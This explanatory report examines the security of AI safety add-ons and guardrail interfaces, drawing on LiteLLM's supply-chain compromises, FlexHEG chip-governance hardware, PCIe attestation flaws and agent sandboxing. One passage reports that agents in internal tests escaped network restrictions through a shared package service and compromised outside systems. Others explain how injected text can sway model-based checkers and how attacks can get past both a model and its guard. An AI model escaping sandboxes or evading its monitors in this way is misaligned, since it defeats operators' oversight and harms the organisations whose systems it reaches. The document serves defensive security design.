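*Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) cites a Wiz estimate that the package was downloaded about 49,000 times. Automated systems may download a package repeatedly, so this figure is not a count of victims. But within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud accounts to see which AI models they gave access to. By 26 October no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach linked to the release.

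### A genuine signature on malware

LiteLLM acknowledged that its own pipeline had "built, signed and published" the October malware. The signature correctly showed that the release came from that pipeline but, like Microsoft's signatures on malicious drivers, did not show whether the code was safe.

In November LiteLLM replaced its stored release-signing key with keyless signing, which leaves no long-lived key for an attacker to steal. This change alone probably would not have stopped the October attack, because an attacker who controls the pipeline can make it sign a malicious release without stealing a key.

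The company also changed how it releases fixes for the most severe flaws. Attackers can use AI agents to study a public fix and work out how to exploit the flaw, sometimes before users have upgraded, so LiteLLM created a private registry that gives organisations the fix before it becomes public. The registry opened on 12 November, and on 23 November the company announced that the security firm Trail of Bits had helped it find further improvements, according to the LiteLLM blog index. Anyone who relies only on public releases waits longer for these fixes, but attackers should also have less to work from in the meantime.

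### Which failures came from an add-on interface

The flaws in custom checks and the leaked API keys came directly from an interface that LiteLLM designed for attaching safety checks to its own product. The interface's main weakness was that it accepted code and ran it inside the gateway. If the gateway had sent messages to a separate service and accepted only a verdict, it would have been much harder for a malicious check to reach the gateway's stored keys.

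The malicious releases in March, May and October came from ordinary software supply-chain failures. The attackers used stolen credentials to publish code under a trusted name, and Telnyx's communications library was vulnerable to the same kind of attack. The AI tools were attractive targets because of the access their users had given them. Trivy's case is slightly different because the scanner was itself an outside security component attached to a build pipeline. Denying the scanner access to the pipeline's publishing credentials would have limited the damage, whatever interface connected the two.

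None of these cases involved a common standard for safety add-ons, so they can't show that a standard would be worse than private interfaces.

These compromises do make the private alternative to a standard look less safe. LiteLLM had already reached about a third of cloud environments without a standard, so the risk of a single flaw affecting many hosts is not unique to standards. A widely adopted standard might concentrate that risk further, particularly if most hosts implemented it with the same software. It would also leave the supply-chain problem largely unsolved, since an add-on's maker would still have to publish updates and keep its credentials safe.

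## Proposed safety hardware for AI chips

LiteLLM and the other AI add-ons described so far are software. Some researchers also want to add hardware to the chips that train and run AI models, so that outsiders can verify or limit what the chips do. One version would plug into a PCI Express slot, which makes it the most direct counterpart of the expansion card. But people chose to buy expansion cards, and an AI company might accept this hardware only because a law or treaty required it.

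### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposed a design called FlexHEG to substitute for an inspector whom everybody trusts. Two countries might agree to limit risky AI training but refuse to let each other's inspectors see how their models work. A module on each chip could check the chip's work and report only whether the owner had kept to the agreement.

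In the 2024 design, a sealed enclosure holds the AI chip, its memory and a second, much simpler processor, which the later papers call the guarantee processor. Everything entering or leaving the chip passes through the guarantee processor, which can read, encrypt or block it. If sensors detect that someone is opening the enclosure, a separate mechanism erases the secret keys and permanently disables the AI chip.

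Suppose the agreement limits the number of calculations that can go into training one model. Thousands of chips may share this work. Each guarantee processor would count its own chip's calculations and attach a signed receipt to the results it passes on. The total for the finished model is

C = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₘ

where each *c* is the count on one receipt. A guarantee processor could then sign a statement that *C* is below the limit, without revealing *C* or anything else about the model. In practice many later results depend on the same earlier one, and Petrie and colleagues list how to avoid counting it twice as an open question.

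The module could only verify compliance with the limit, or it could also enforce the limit by refusing any calculation that would exceed it. It could not determine the owner's intentions in either case. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a search for software vulnerabilities, which looks the same to the module whether the owner plans to repair or exploit them.

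### Where the module would go

Building the guarantee processor into the AI chip would give the best security but take the longest. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, estimate that manufacturers would need 1 to 4 years to change the leading designs, and that the new chips would need another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace the old ones in frontier AI development. A manufacturer that started in April 2025, when they wrote, would reach that point between about the end of 2028 and early 2033. That is later than 2027, the year by which Petrie and Aarne wanted FlexHEG ready for large-scale use.

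An outside supplier could add a module to existing servers sooner. Petrie and Aarne suggest using a free PCI Express slot and reading the AI chip's memory through DMA, which Nvidia already supports for third-party devices. The module would then be in much the same position as the malicious network card in the Thunderclap study, and could read a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training). Nvidia's confidential computing, which is meant to keep a customer's work private even from the company running the server, blocks this kind of access, so Nvidia might have to change that protection.

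A plug-in module also relies on readings that pass through other components, and a sophisticated owner might be able to falsify those readings. Replacing a server's network card with a FlexHEG version would make this harder, because chips in different servers have to communicate through it. Amazon already uses its own network cards in some Nvidia systems, so the substitution is practical. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) supports the idea but describes FlexHEG modules as conceptual.

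### Who could change the rules

The module's rules would be in its firmware. Depending on the design, the power to change them could belong to the chip's owner alone or to a group of states. In the 2024 version, the module accepts new firmware only if *k* out of *n* authorised parties have signed it. An attacker who wants to install malicious rules needs *k* signing keys, but

n − k + 1

parties can block an update by refusing to sign. With five signatures required out of seven, an attacker needs five keys and any three parties can block a change. Requiring more signatures protects better against malicious updates, but it also makes it easier to hold up a security fix.

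To stop owners from ignoring new rules, the module could block a chip that had not installed an update for, say, three months. The signatories could then shut down chips around the world by withholding updates. Petrie and colleagues suggest limiting this power by letting every chip return to a permanently approved firmware version that enforces only one minimal rule, such as a cap on how many chips can work together.

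The permanent version would recreate the problem of old signed drivers. If somebody found a serious flaw in it, revoking it would break the promise that made it acceptable to owners. The 2024 report lists faulty updates and stolen or deleted keys among the problems that still need research.

FlexHEG would be open in a different sense from ISA or PCI, because anyone could inspect the design but only approved modules would count as compliant. Requiring approval would avoid the problem Windows had with thousands of drivers from developers Microsoft barely knew, but it would not remove the risk of a flaw shared by every host.

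### What the designers say about misuse

Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that governments could use the hardware for more efficient mass surveillance and control. They propose putting it only in data centre chips, not personal devices, and letting owners review any information before it leaves. They argue that a determined government could get similar results by selling powerful chips only to licensed cloud companies and making those companies monitor their customers.

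Governments can already conduct surveillance, but making it cheaper could lead to more of it. Petrie and colleagues wrote in 2025 that a global system for controlling computing would have "significant potential for abuse". Their main safeguard is to require several major states to approve each rule. This would make it harder for one government to pursue its own political aims, but it would do little to protect people whose governments all wanted the same restriction.

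The 2024 report acknowledges that another processor will "inevitably add complexity" and some attack surface, and that the proposed one has extensive access by design. The designers would keep the processor simple, publish its code and test it thoroughly. It would not need an internet connection, since the owner could carry updates to it by hand.

They also expect the enclosure to block some physical attacks, and the guarantee processor could encrypt traffic between chips, making models harder to steal. They roughly estimate that encrypting all of this traffic without dedicated hardware would take about 3 per cent of an Nvidia H100's computing power. They therefore think the module could make the whole system safer, even though it adds attack surface.

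### Nvidia's objection and the replies

In August 2025 Nvidia published a statement against any such control over its chips. PC Perspective's *NVIDIA Says No To Backdoors In Their Hardware* (2025) explains that the Chinese government had accused the company of putting backdoors in its H20 chips, which Nvidia denied. Meanwhile, the US Congress was considering a bill that would require location checks and an assessment of ways to stop unauthorised use.

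In the statement *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., argues that a remote off switch is dangerous even if governments mean well, because anyone who steals the regulator's credentials or finds a flaw in the mechanism could use it too. Nvidia's chips are in medical scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars as well as AI data centres, so the same flaw could endanger people in many places at once. If the switch is part of the hardware, the owner cannot remove it after someone discovers the flaw.

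Reber compares these controls to the Clipper chip, which the NSA introduced in 1993 and which was meant to give users strong encryption while the government kept a way to read their messages. Two government agencies each held half of every chip's key. Researchers found fundamental flaws, and Reber adds that the government's access undermined users' confidence. The best-known flaw, which Matt Blaze of AT&T published in 1994, let people use the encryption while blocking the government's access. A similar flaw in FlexHEG could leave companies paying for hardware that did not enforce the agreement.

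The comparison with Clipper is weaker in other respects. FlexHEG's design would be public, while Clipper's encryption method was classified. One government held both halves of a Clipper key, but several states would have to approve a FlexHEG rule. The 2025 design keeps the mechanism that destroys a chip separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody can trigger the destruction remotely. Even with a public design, however, a FlexHEG module that enforces rules could still stop a chip from working.

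Supporters can also point out that Nvidia already has extensive control over its chips. Petrie and Aarne note that the chips contain small processors with access to everything on the chip, and that secure start-up accepts only firmware the manufacturer has signed. They think modified firmware might be able to make a chip need periodic permission to keep running. A thief with Nvidia's signing keys could therefore already do serious damage. This weakens the claim that outside controls would introduce an entirely new kind of risk, although giving another party similar power would still increase the risk.

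The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, said in March 2026 that the tracking required by the bill was "potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays an interview in which Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him they could do it. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when asked to confirm his account. Even if Foster is right, the feasibility of tracking does not answer Reber's security argument.

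Reber accepted optional software that customers control, but on 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that companies outside the United States that rent out its chips would have to adopt its previously optional Fleet Intelligence software (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The software can track processors for US government audits, but it is not a kill switch.

### The Chip Security Act in December 2026

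The Chip Security Act, which Foster supports, dates from May 2025 and is meant to detect the smuggling of advanced AI chips to China. It was close to passing by early December 2026, after House and Senate leaders agreed to attach it and two other export-control bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott gave the last approval they needed. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes Politico calling his support "a significant endorsement". As of 4 December, congressional leaders had not released the final text.

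The Chip Security Act would require much less than FlexHEG. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March. That version gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. The mechanism can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and periodic audits of the buyer's premises would qualify. Rehman objects that visits on a predictable schedule would give smugglers time to move the evidence. The strictest option Newsroom America describes would make a chip signal its location.

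Under this version of the act, Nvidia could comply without attaching outside hardware. The quoted requirement is to detect diverted chips, not to disable them. The act could still matter for FlexHEG if manufacturers built location checks that somebody later extended to enforce other rules.

### How a PCI Express device proves its identity

A host that accepts an outside module needs a way to identify it. Older systems accepted whatever identity a card reported, but newer PCI Express devices can use three standards that give the host much better evidence.

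The first, SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), lets a device prove its identity. The device holds a private key and a certificate from its manufacturer. The host sends a fresh random number *r*, and the device returns

s = Sign(private key, r + f)

where *f* is a cryptographic fingerprint of its firmware and the plus sign means that the device joins the two values before signing them. The host checks *s* against the certificate and compares *f* with the fingerprint it expects. The Thunderclap device could claim to be an Intel network card, but it could not have produced this signature without a genuine card's key.

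Once the host accepts the device, IDE (Integrity and Data Encryption) encrypts the traffic between them and detects changes to it. Under TDISP (TEE Device Interface Security Protocol), the device then locks its settings and reports them to a protected virtual machine, which allows or denies it access to private memory. A safety module admitted this way could read data that the server's operator cannot.

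These standards make a module harder to impersonate or tamper with, but, like driver signatures, they do not show that its code is safe.

On 9 December 2025, CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerabilities identified in PCIe Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) protocol specification* disclosed three flaws in the link protection itself that could let a receiver accept out-of-date or incorrect data. Intel employees found them, according to SecurityWeek's *Intel, AMD Processors Affected by PCIe Vulnerabilities*. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-9614* (2025) explains that when a device moves from one user to another, one of the flaws could let data written under the previous user's protection arrive in the new user's session. Another flaw, which involves delayed replies, also undermines TDISP, according to Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in PCI Express (PCIe) Base Specification documentation*.

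An attacker needs physical or low-level access, and AMD's *PCIe Specification Issues* scores the flaw in message ordering at only 1.8 out of 10. INCIBE gives the flaw affecting reassigned devices 6.5 under an older version of the scoring system. Intel and AMD confirmed that they had affected products, Nvidia and three other companies reported none, and the status of 19 more entries was unknown. The operating system may not detect an attack, so a safety module could approve a computation based on old data without anyone realising.

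The mistakes were in the specification, so a manufacturer could follow it correctly and still build a vulnerable product. The common standard also made the repair easier to share, since PCI-SIG issued one set of corrections, with updated tests, for every manufacturer to use.

### Observing a chip and controlling it

The damage from a compromised module depends on what it can read and what it can change.

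| What the module can do | What an attacker could learn | What an attacker could change |
|---|---|---|
| Report location | Where the owner keeps its chips | Location reports |
| Read memory and traffic | Model weights, training data and users' messages | Statements about how the owner used the chips |
| Approve or block work | The same, if it reads the same data | Which computations run, including stopping them all |
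| Write to memory | The same, if it reads the same data | The model itself |

A module that only observes a chip can still do serious harm, because it could be used to steal a model, and a company cannot make a stolen model secret again. Measuring less would reduce this risk. One FlexHEG prototype measures a chip's power use, which reveals far less than reading its memory would but supports fewer conclusions about what the chip is doing.

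Some proposed rules would require the module to do more than observe. The 2024 report suggests that the module might write random starting weights into memory, so that an owner could not secretly start with an already trained model. An attacker who controlled this function could alter a model without stopping the chip, and the owner might take much longer to notice the change than a shutdown.

The two kinds of module also differ in how an owner could respond to a newly discovered flaw. Kubernetes administrators could switch off the vulnerable ingress-nginx check until they had updated it. An enforcing FlexHEG module would have to prevent its owner from switching it off, because an owner who could do so could also escape the rules. The owner of a plug-in module that only observes could disconnect it and keep working, but could not prove compliance until a corrected version arrived.

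## What a common interface changes, and which safeguards carry over

A private connector joins one AI application to one safety add-on, while a standard connector joins an application or add-on to everything else that follows the standard. Developers would need to write far fewer standard connectors, but a flaw in one could affect many more users. Nobody seems to have measured how these effects balance, so the numbers below are invented to show what the balance depends on.

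### Three hundred connectors or thirty-five

Suppose 20 AI applications use the same 15 add-ons. With private interfaces, developers need a connector for each pairing, or 20 × 15 = 300. Model Context Protocol's interceptor working group calls this an "M × N integration problem". With a standard interface, each application and each add-on needs one connector, or 20 + 15 = 35.

Assume that every connector has a 2 per cent chance of a serious flaw and that flaws occur independently. Among the 300 private connectors we would expect 300 × 0.02 = 6 flaws, each exposing one pairing. Among the 35 standard connectors we would expect only 0.7 flaws. But a flaw on an application's side exposes its links to all 15 add-ons, and a flaw on an add-on's side exposes its links to all 20 applications:

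(20 × 0.02 × 15) + (15 × 0.02 × 20) = 12 exposed pairings

This counts a pairing twice if both ends are flawed. Correcting for that gives 11.9.

| Arrangement | Expected flawed connectors | Chance of at least one flaw | Expected exposed pairings | Most pairings one flaw can expose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 private connectors | 6 | 99.8% | 6 | 1 |
| 35 standard connectors, written separately | 0.7 | 51% | about 12 | 20 |
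| 35 standard connectors, all running the same code | 0.7 (all or none) | 2% | 6 | 300 |

Separately written standard connectors double the average exposure because each pairing depends on two connectors instead of one. Extra review would bring exposure back to the level of private connectors if it cut the flaw rate to about 1 per cent, however many applications and add-ons there are. If a private connector also consisted of two separately written halves, each with a 2 per cent chance of a flaw, exposure would be equal without the extra review.

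Halving the flaw rate seems achievable. A review budget of 600 hours would allow two hours for each private connector or about 17 for each standard one. But no one seems to have directly measured how much the extra review time would help, and AppArmor's flaws remained in public code for years.

If all the connectors run the same code, the average exposure is the same as with private connectors, but there is a 98 per cent chance that nothing is wrong and a 2 per cent chance that all 300 pairings are exposed at once. A single company might gladly accept those odds, but a regulator worried about many companies failing on the same day might prefer six unrelated flaws.

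The example favours a standard because it assumes that every application uses every add-on. If each application used only one, 20 private connectors would be enough. The example also leaves out the choices of attackers, who would probably spend more effort on a connector that many companies use.

### The monoculture argument

*CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) argued that almost everyone's dependence on Microsoft Windows was dangerous. Worms such as Slammer spread quickly because nearly every computer they reached had the same flaws. Spare computers help when parts fail at random, but a spare with the same flaw will fail in the same attack. The paper recommended using more than one kind of system, as farmers grow more than one crop.

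They were criticising a single product, and they also faulted Microsoft for not publishing stable interfaces, because this made its components hard to replace. The second criticism supports a standard interface for safety add-ons. With one, an operator could replace a flawed filter with a competitor's, or run two filters from different suppliers, without writing new connectors.

A monoculture could still develop if most developers built on the same library. A design shared by MCP's official libraries has already caused a dispute. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol includes a critical remote code execution vulnerability* describes research by OX Security, which found that the Python, TypeScript, Java and Rust libraries would all run whatever command a configuration supplied for starting a local server. OX estimated that this affected up to 200,000 servers.

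Anthropic, which maintains the libraries, called the behaviour "expected" and declined to change it. LiteLLM and at least one other project issued their own fixes, but several products were still unfixed when the article appeared. A software developer commenting on the article sided with Anthropic, arguing that the function exists to start programs and that marketplaces should vet what they distribute. Whoever is right, a standard's users get a single shared fix only if its maintainers agree that something needs fixing. Writing the library in four languages didn't help either, because all four versions followed the same design.

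The later evidence on concentration is mixed. Geer, Jardine and Leverett (2020), in *On market concentration and cybersecurity risk*, accept that large suppliers can provide better protection. An antivirus company with many customers, for example, sees new malware sooner. But a large supplier also attracts more attacks. They compare a small organisation that stops 75 per cent of attacks with a large one that stops 99.9 per cent. If the small organisation faces one attack, it is safer relying on the large one only if the large one faces no more than 287, because

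0.999²⁸⁷ ≈ 0.75

The large supplier should do better than the formula suggests, because the formula treats every attack as an independent test. Many attacks repeat the same technique, and a supplier that has learned to block one of them may block the rest.

They also cite data on 300 companies, in which large companies took 157 days longer than small ones to fix three-quarters of the flaws that attackers were not yet exploiting. But these data compare companies by size, and a popular library may have a very small team. The figures on damage are more relevant. The median security incident cost $77,200 when it affected one organisation and $999,500 when it spread to several.

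Several independent implementations of a standard would limit the damage from coding mistakes, but not from mistakes in the standard itself, such as the flaws in PCI Express link protection. Someone would have to pay for the duplicated work.

A standard can also include safeguards that private interfaces leave to each developer. Yoo (2026) argues in *The Role of Standards in Enabling the AI Stack* that when several companies supply parts of an AI system, standards clarify which company handles each function. On the blog of SIGPLAN, a group for programming-language researchers, Shraddha Barke and colleagues propose a standard software layer around AI models. The layer would check permissions before every tool call, and a standards body could require user confirmation for certain calls.

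### An outside component in a trusted position

Securing an operating system starts with deciding which components to trust. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, compare the language model to an untrusted user, the software that runs the agent to the kernel, and tools to system calls. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) divides the system similarly and places whatever approves or rejects actions in the trusted computing base, the set of components that must work correctly for the system to be secure.

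A third-party safety add-on comes from an outside supplier, as a third-party driver does, but its job is to approve or reject actions. The operator has to rely on its decisions while limiting the harm it could do in other ways, so the safeguards from operating systems can solve only part of the problem.

### Least access

A validator that limits refunds needs only the amount and perhaps the order number, so an operator applying least access would withhold the rest of the conversation and the password to the payment system.

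According to *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025), an agent typically has access to all its tools whether or not the current task needs them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* explains that this is hard to change because an agent's task depends on what the user types and can change along the way. A phone app does a fixed set of tasks, so its developer can list the permissions it needs in advance. Many safety add-ons are more like phone apps. A refund limit, for example, does the same job every day, so its supplier could declare the permissions it needs before the operator installs it.

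The draft MCP extension lets an interceptor subscribe only to the events it needs, but it recommends least privilege rather than requiring it. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* (2025), a draft specification for checking MCP traffic, has a list of permitted tools that is empty by default. While the list is empty, the gateway permits every tool that the operator has not specifically denied. This seems inconsistent with the document's principle that unknown agents should start with no access to tools.

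Limiting each add-on to the permissions it needs mostly takes people's time, because somebody has to work out what those permissions are and update them when the add-on changes. Pirch and colleagues warn that users tire of permission requests and approve too much. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that developers cannot enforce least privilege alone. An open-source agent installed directly on someone's computer may run with all of that person's permissions, and an attacker who compromises it can take over the machine.

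### Isolation from the host

Pirch and colleagues tested 16 attacks on four open-source agents that accept outside extensions. They counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts. OpenClaw, which does not use a sandbox by default, was vulnerable to all 16. Five of the attacks tried to cross the boundary that a sandbox protects, and these succeeded in only two of 15 cases against the other three agents. None of the four agents protected one user's data from another user.

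These extensions gave the agents new abilities rather than checking their safety, but safety add-ons need isolation for the same reasons. IronClaw, the agent designed with the most attention to security, runs tools in a sandbox when it calls them directly but not when it reaches them through an MCP server. A safety add-on attached through a common interface could likewise lack protection that the host applies to its own components.

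Services shared between sandboxes can also defeat isolation. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* discusses an incident in which agents in OpenAI's internal tests got around network restrictions through a shared service for downloading software packages. They then compromised systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Each test had its own sandbox, but all could reach the package service. An operator who isolates several add-ons and then connects them all to one logging service should protect that service as carefully as the sandboxes.

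Moving an add-on to a separate server takes time on every message. If a check takes a twentieth of a second and runs on both the request and the response, it adds

40 × 2 × 0.05 = 4 seconds

to a task with 40 tool calls. That hardly matters for an agent working overnight, but a customer waiting for a reply would notice.

### Powers that can only restrict

*AgentKernel* (2026) applies the restrictive approach of Linux's security hooks to agents. The developer sets the maximum permissions, the operator grants some of them, and a separate security layer can reduce those further depending on the circumstances. An added check can therefore block too much, but it cannot give an agent permissions the operator withheld.

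This also makes changes easier to review. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that narrowing the set of permitted actions keeps every earlier prohibition in place, as long as the rules keep their meaning and the system enforces them correctly. For example, an operator could add a tenth validator without rechecking what the first nine prohibit.

Validators in the MCP draft fit this model as long as the host never lets one validator's approval override another's refusal. Microsoft's gateway applies a similar rule to tools, blocking any that appear on both the permitted and the denied list.

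However, a purely restrictive add-on cannot repair a message, for example by removing a card number that a customer included by mistake. Even a mutator that can only delete text isn't completely safe, because deleting the word "not" can reverse an instruction.

### Signing with fast revocation

The signature on a safety add-on should cover its rules and any model it uses as well as its code, since the CrowdStrike outage showed how much harm a data file can do. The host also needs prompt notice when a version is no longer acceptable.

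Current AI interfaces provide parts of this. MCP Hangar's *ADR-004* (2026) describes a proposal to make MCP servers publish a cryptographic fingerprint for every tool, so that users could accept only the version they had chosen. The proposal had not become part of the protocol by 1 May 2026. Microsoft's gateway also keeps fingerprints, but they cover only a tool's description and the format of its inputs. If the supplier changed the tool's code without changing either, the fingerprint would stay the same.

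MCP registries also screen submissions poorly. OX Security got a test package with a malicious function into nine of the 11 it tried, according to Tom's Hardware.

Short-lived permission might work better than a list of revoked versions. Microsoft's gateway gives agents sessions that expire after an hour by default, and an administrator can cancel one immediately. If add-ons also had to renew their permission every hour, a host that missed a revocation notice would still reject a flawed version within an hour, whereas Windows computers can keep accepting old start-up code for years. But if the renewal service failed for more than an hour, every add-on that relied on it would stop.

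Revoking a safety add-on also removes the protection it provided. Someone whose printer driver is revoked can't print, but an operator whose only filter is revoked must either shut down the service or run it unfiltered. Keeping a second filter ready would avoid this, but the operator would have to pay for both.

### Attestation

A signature identifies the file that a supplier released. When the add-on runs on the supplier's server, the operator cannot inspect that file and has to trust that the supplier is running it. Attestation could provide evidence of which version is running.

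*AgenticOS* (2026), a proposed operating system for agents, relies on signed components and on remote attestation, in which one machine proves to another what software it has started. Its security analysis assumes that the processor's isolation features work, that the core is small enough to audit thoroughly, and that the policy supplier is trustworthy. An add-on supplier would need suitable hardware to offer the same evidence, and an operator would need an up-to-date list of acceptable versions, which would change each time the supplier retrained its filter.

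The MCP draft leaves signed results for a later version, and a signature alone would not identify the software that produced a result. Attestation may not be worth the trouble for an add-on that runs on the operator's own server, because the operator already controls which software starts there.

### Staged updates

The MCP draft's audit mode would let an operator run a new version of a filter beside the old one and compare their decisions on real messages. MCP Hangar's proxy also has a warning mode, between auditing and blocking.

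Judging the results would be harder than it was for CrowdStrike. A crashed computer is obvious, but a filter that misses more attacks blocks fewer messages, which could look like an improvement. So the operator would need to include test messages whose correct verdicts are known.

Small trials also miss rare faults. If a new version mishandles one message in 10,000, the chance of seeing the problem among the first 1,000 messages is

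1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

A trial of 30,000 messages would raise the chance to about 95 per cent, but it would also delay any new protection for longer.

Operators can run such trials only if they control when the update happens. A supplier that runs its filter as a remote service can change it for everyone at once, as CrowdStrike did with its content files. To prevent this, a standard could require remote suppliers to keep the previous version available for a fixed period. The supplier would then have to run and secure two versions.

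### Choosing how a check fails

Microsoft's gateway is stricter in principle than the MCP draft, because its specification requires every component to deny on error, while the draft lets some checks fail open.

Its detailed rules are less consistent. The specification lists failure behaviour for 14 operations. For 12 of them, the response is to block the action, reject a credential or treat the content as unsafe. The other two effectively fail open. If the gateway cannot reach the public database of known vulnerabilities, it logs an error and returns an empty list, the same result it gives for a component with no known flaws. If the check for unexpected changes to tools fails, the gateway accepts the current tools as its new baseline and reports no change.

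Both choices may be justified, since few operators would want an outage at a public database to stop their service. But an operator who read only the general principle would misunderstand what happens. A third result, "unknown", would let the host decide whether to continue, though every host would then have to handle one more case.

### Filters have to read what they check

Least access works less well for a content filter than for a refund limit, because nobody can tell in advance which messages will contain the details the filter looks for.

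Controlling where the filter can send text may therefore matter more than controlling what it can read. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses 11 attacks on AI products and finds that all 11 involved information going somewhere it should not have. An operator could run the filter in a sandbox with no network connection, so that only its verdict could leave. The filter could still read everything, but it could pass on very little of it.

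A supplier might object to giving customers a copy of the model it sells, because competitors could copy it and attackers could study it for weaknesses. Much of the conflict between an operator's privacy and a supplier's secrecy is commercial, and a technical standard cannot settle it.

### Mutators can change what the model is told

A Linux security module can stop a program from opening a file, but its hooks were not designed to rewrite the file's contents as the program reads it. A mutator can rewrite messages in transit.

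If the mutator that Bloomberg (2026) describes added the wrong earnings date to a user's question, the model would probably repeat it, and the answer would look no different from a correct one. A sandbox would not help, since the mutator would be doing what the operator installed it to do. Marking the added text with its source would at least help an investigator find the error later. For important facts, the host could check the addition against a second source, but the operator would have to find and maintain that source.

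### Wrong verdicts cause harm without a break-in

Most of the safeguards inherited from operating systems are meant to stop a component from doing things it isn't allowed to do, but a filter can be free of malicious code, isolated and correctly signed and still block or allow the wrong things.

Suppose a service receives 100,000 messages, of which 100 are attacks. A filter that catches 95 per cent of the attacks and wrongly blocks 1 per cent of harmless messages would block 95 attacks and 999 harmless messages, so about 91 per cent of the messages it blocked would be harmless. Five such filters making independent mistakes would together block about 4,900 harmless messages, which could include a customer's report of a dangerous fault in a heater.

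In *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that robots need several kinds of safety check because each misses different dangers. A filter that prevents collisions cannot recognise when handing someone a knife may be dangerous, and a model that can may be too slow to prevent a collision. They want guardrails that engineers can verify and update separately and that the robot cannot bypass.

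This supports a common interface, since an operator could combine checks from different specialists. But Kim and colleagues also want engineers to design the checks together, partly so that the system as a whole is not overcautious. Suppliers who have never met cannot easily do that. A standard could help by letting each filter report a confidence score instead of only "allow" or "deny", although one supplier's 80 per cent might not mean the same as another's.

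### Text can act as an instruction to the check

Processors can mark an area of memory as data, so that an attacker who puts code there cannot run it directly. Language models have no equally reliable way to separate instructions from the text they are processing. Pirch and colleagues regard defences against hidden instructions as attempts to provide this separation, but conclude that none provides it dependably.

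A safety add-on that uses a language model has the same weakness as the model it protects, because the message it examines may contain text that influences its verdict. The add-on can therefore give a wrong answer even if its code has no bugs and nobody has broken into its server. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls such checks "unpredictably probabilistic reference monitors". Adding another model-based check may not help as much as expected, because researchers have found attacks that get past both a model and its guard.

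Model-based checks can still stop many attacks. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* supports using them alongside fixed rules, which should ultimately determine whether a protected action is allowed. A refund limit works well as a fixed rule because nothing a customer writes can change the result of comparing $4,000 with $100. "Do not disclose sensitive information" is much harder to turn into such a rule because what counts as sensitive depends on who is asking and why. A language model can translate the instruction into formal rules, but researchers do not yet have a reliable way to confirm that the translation is correct.
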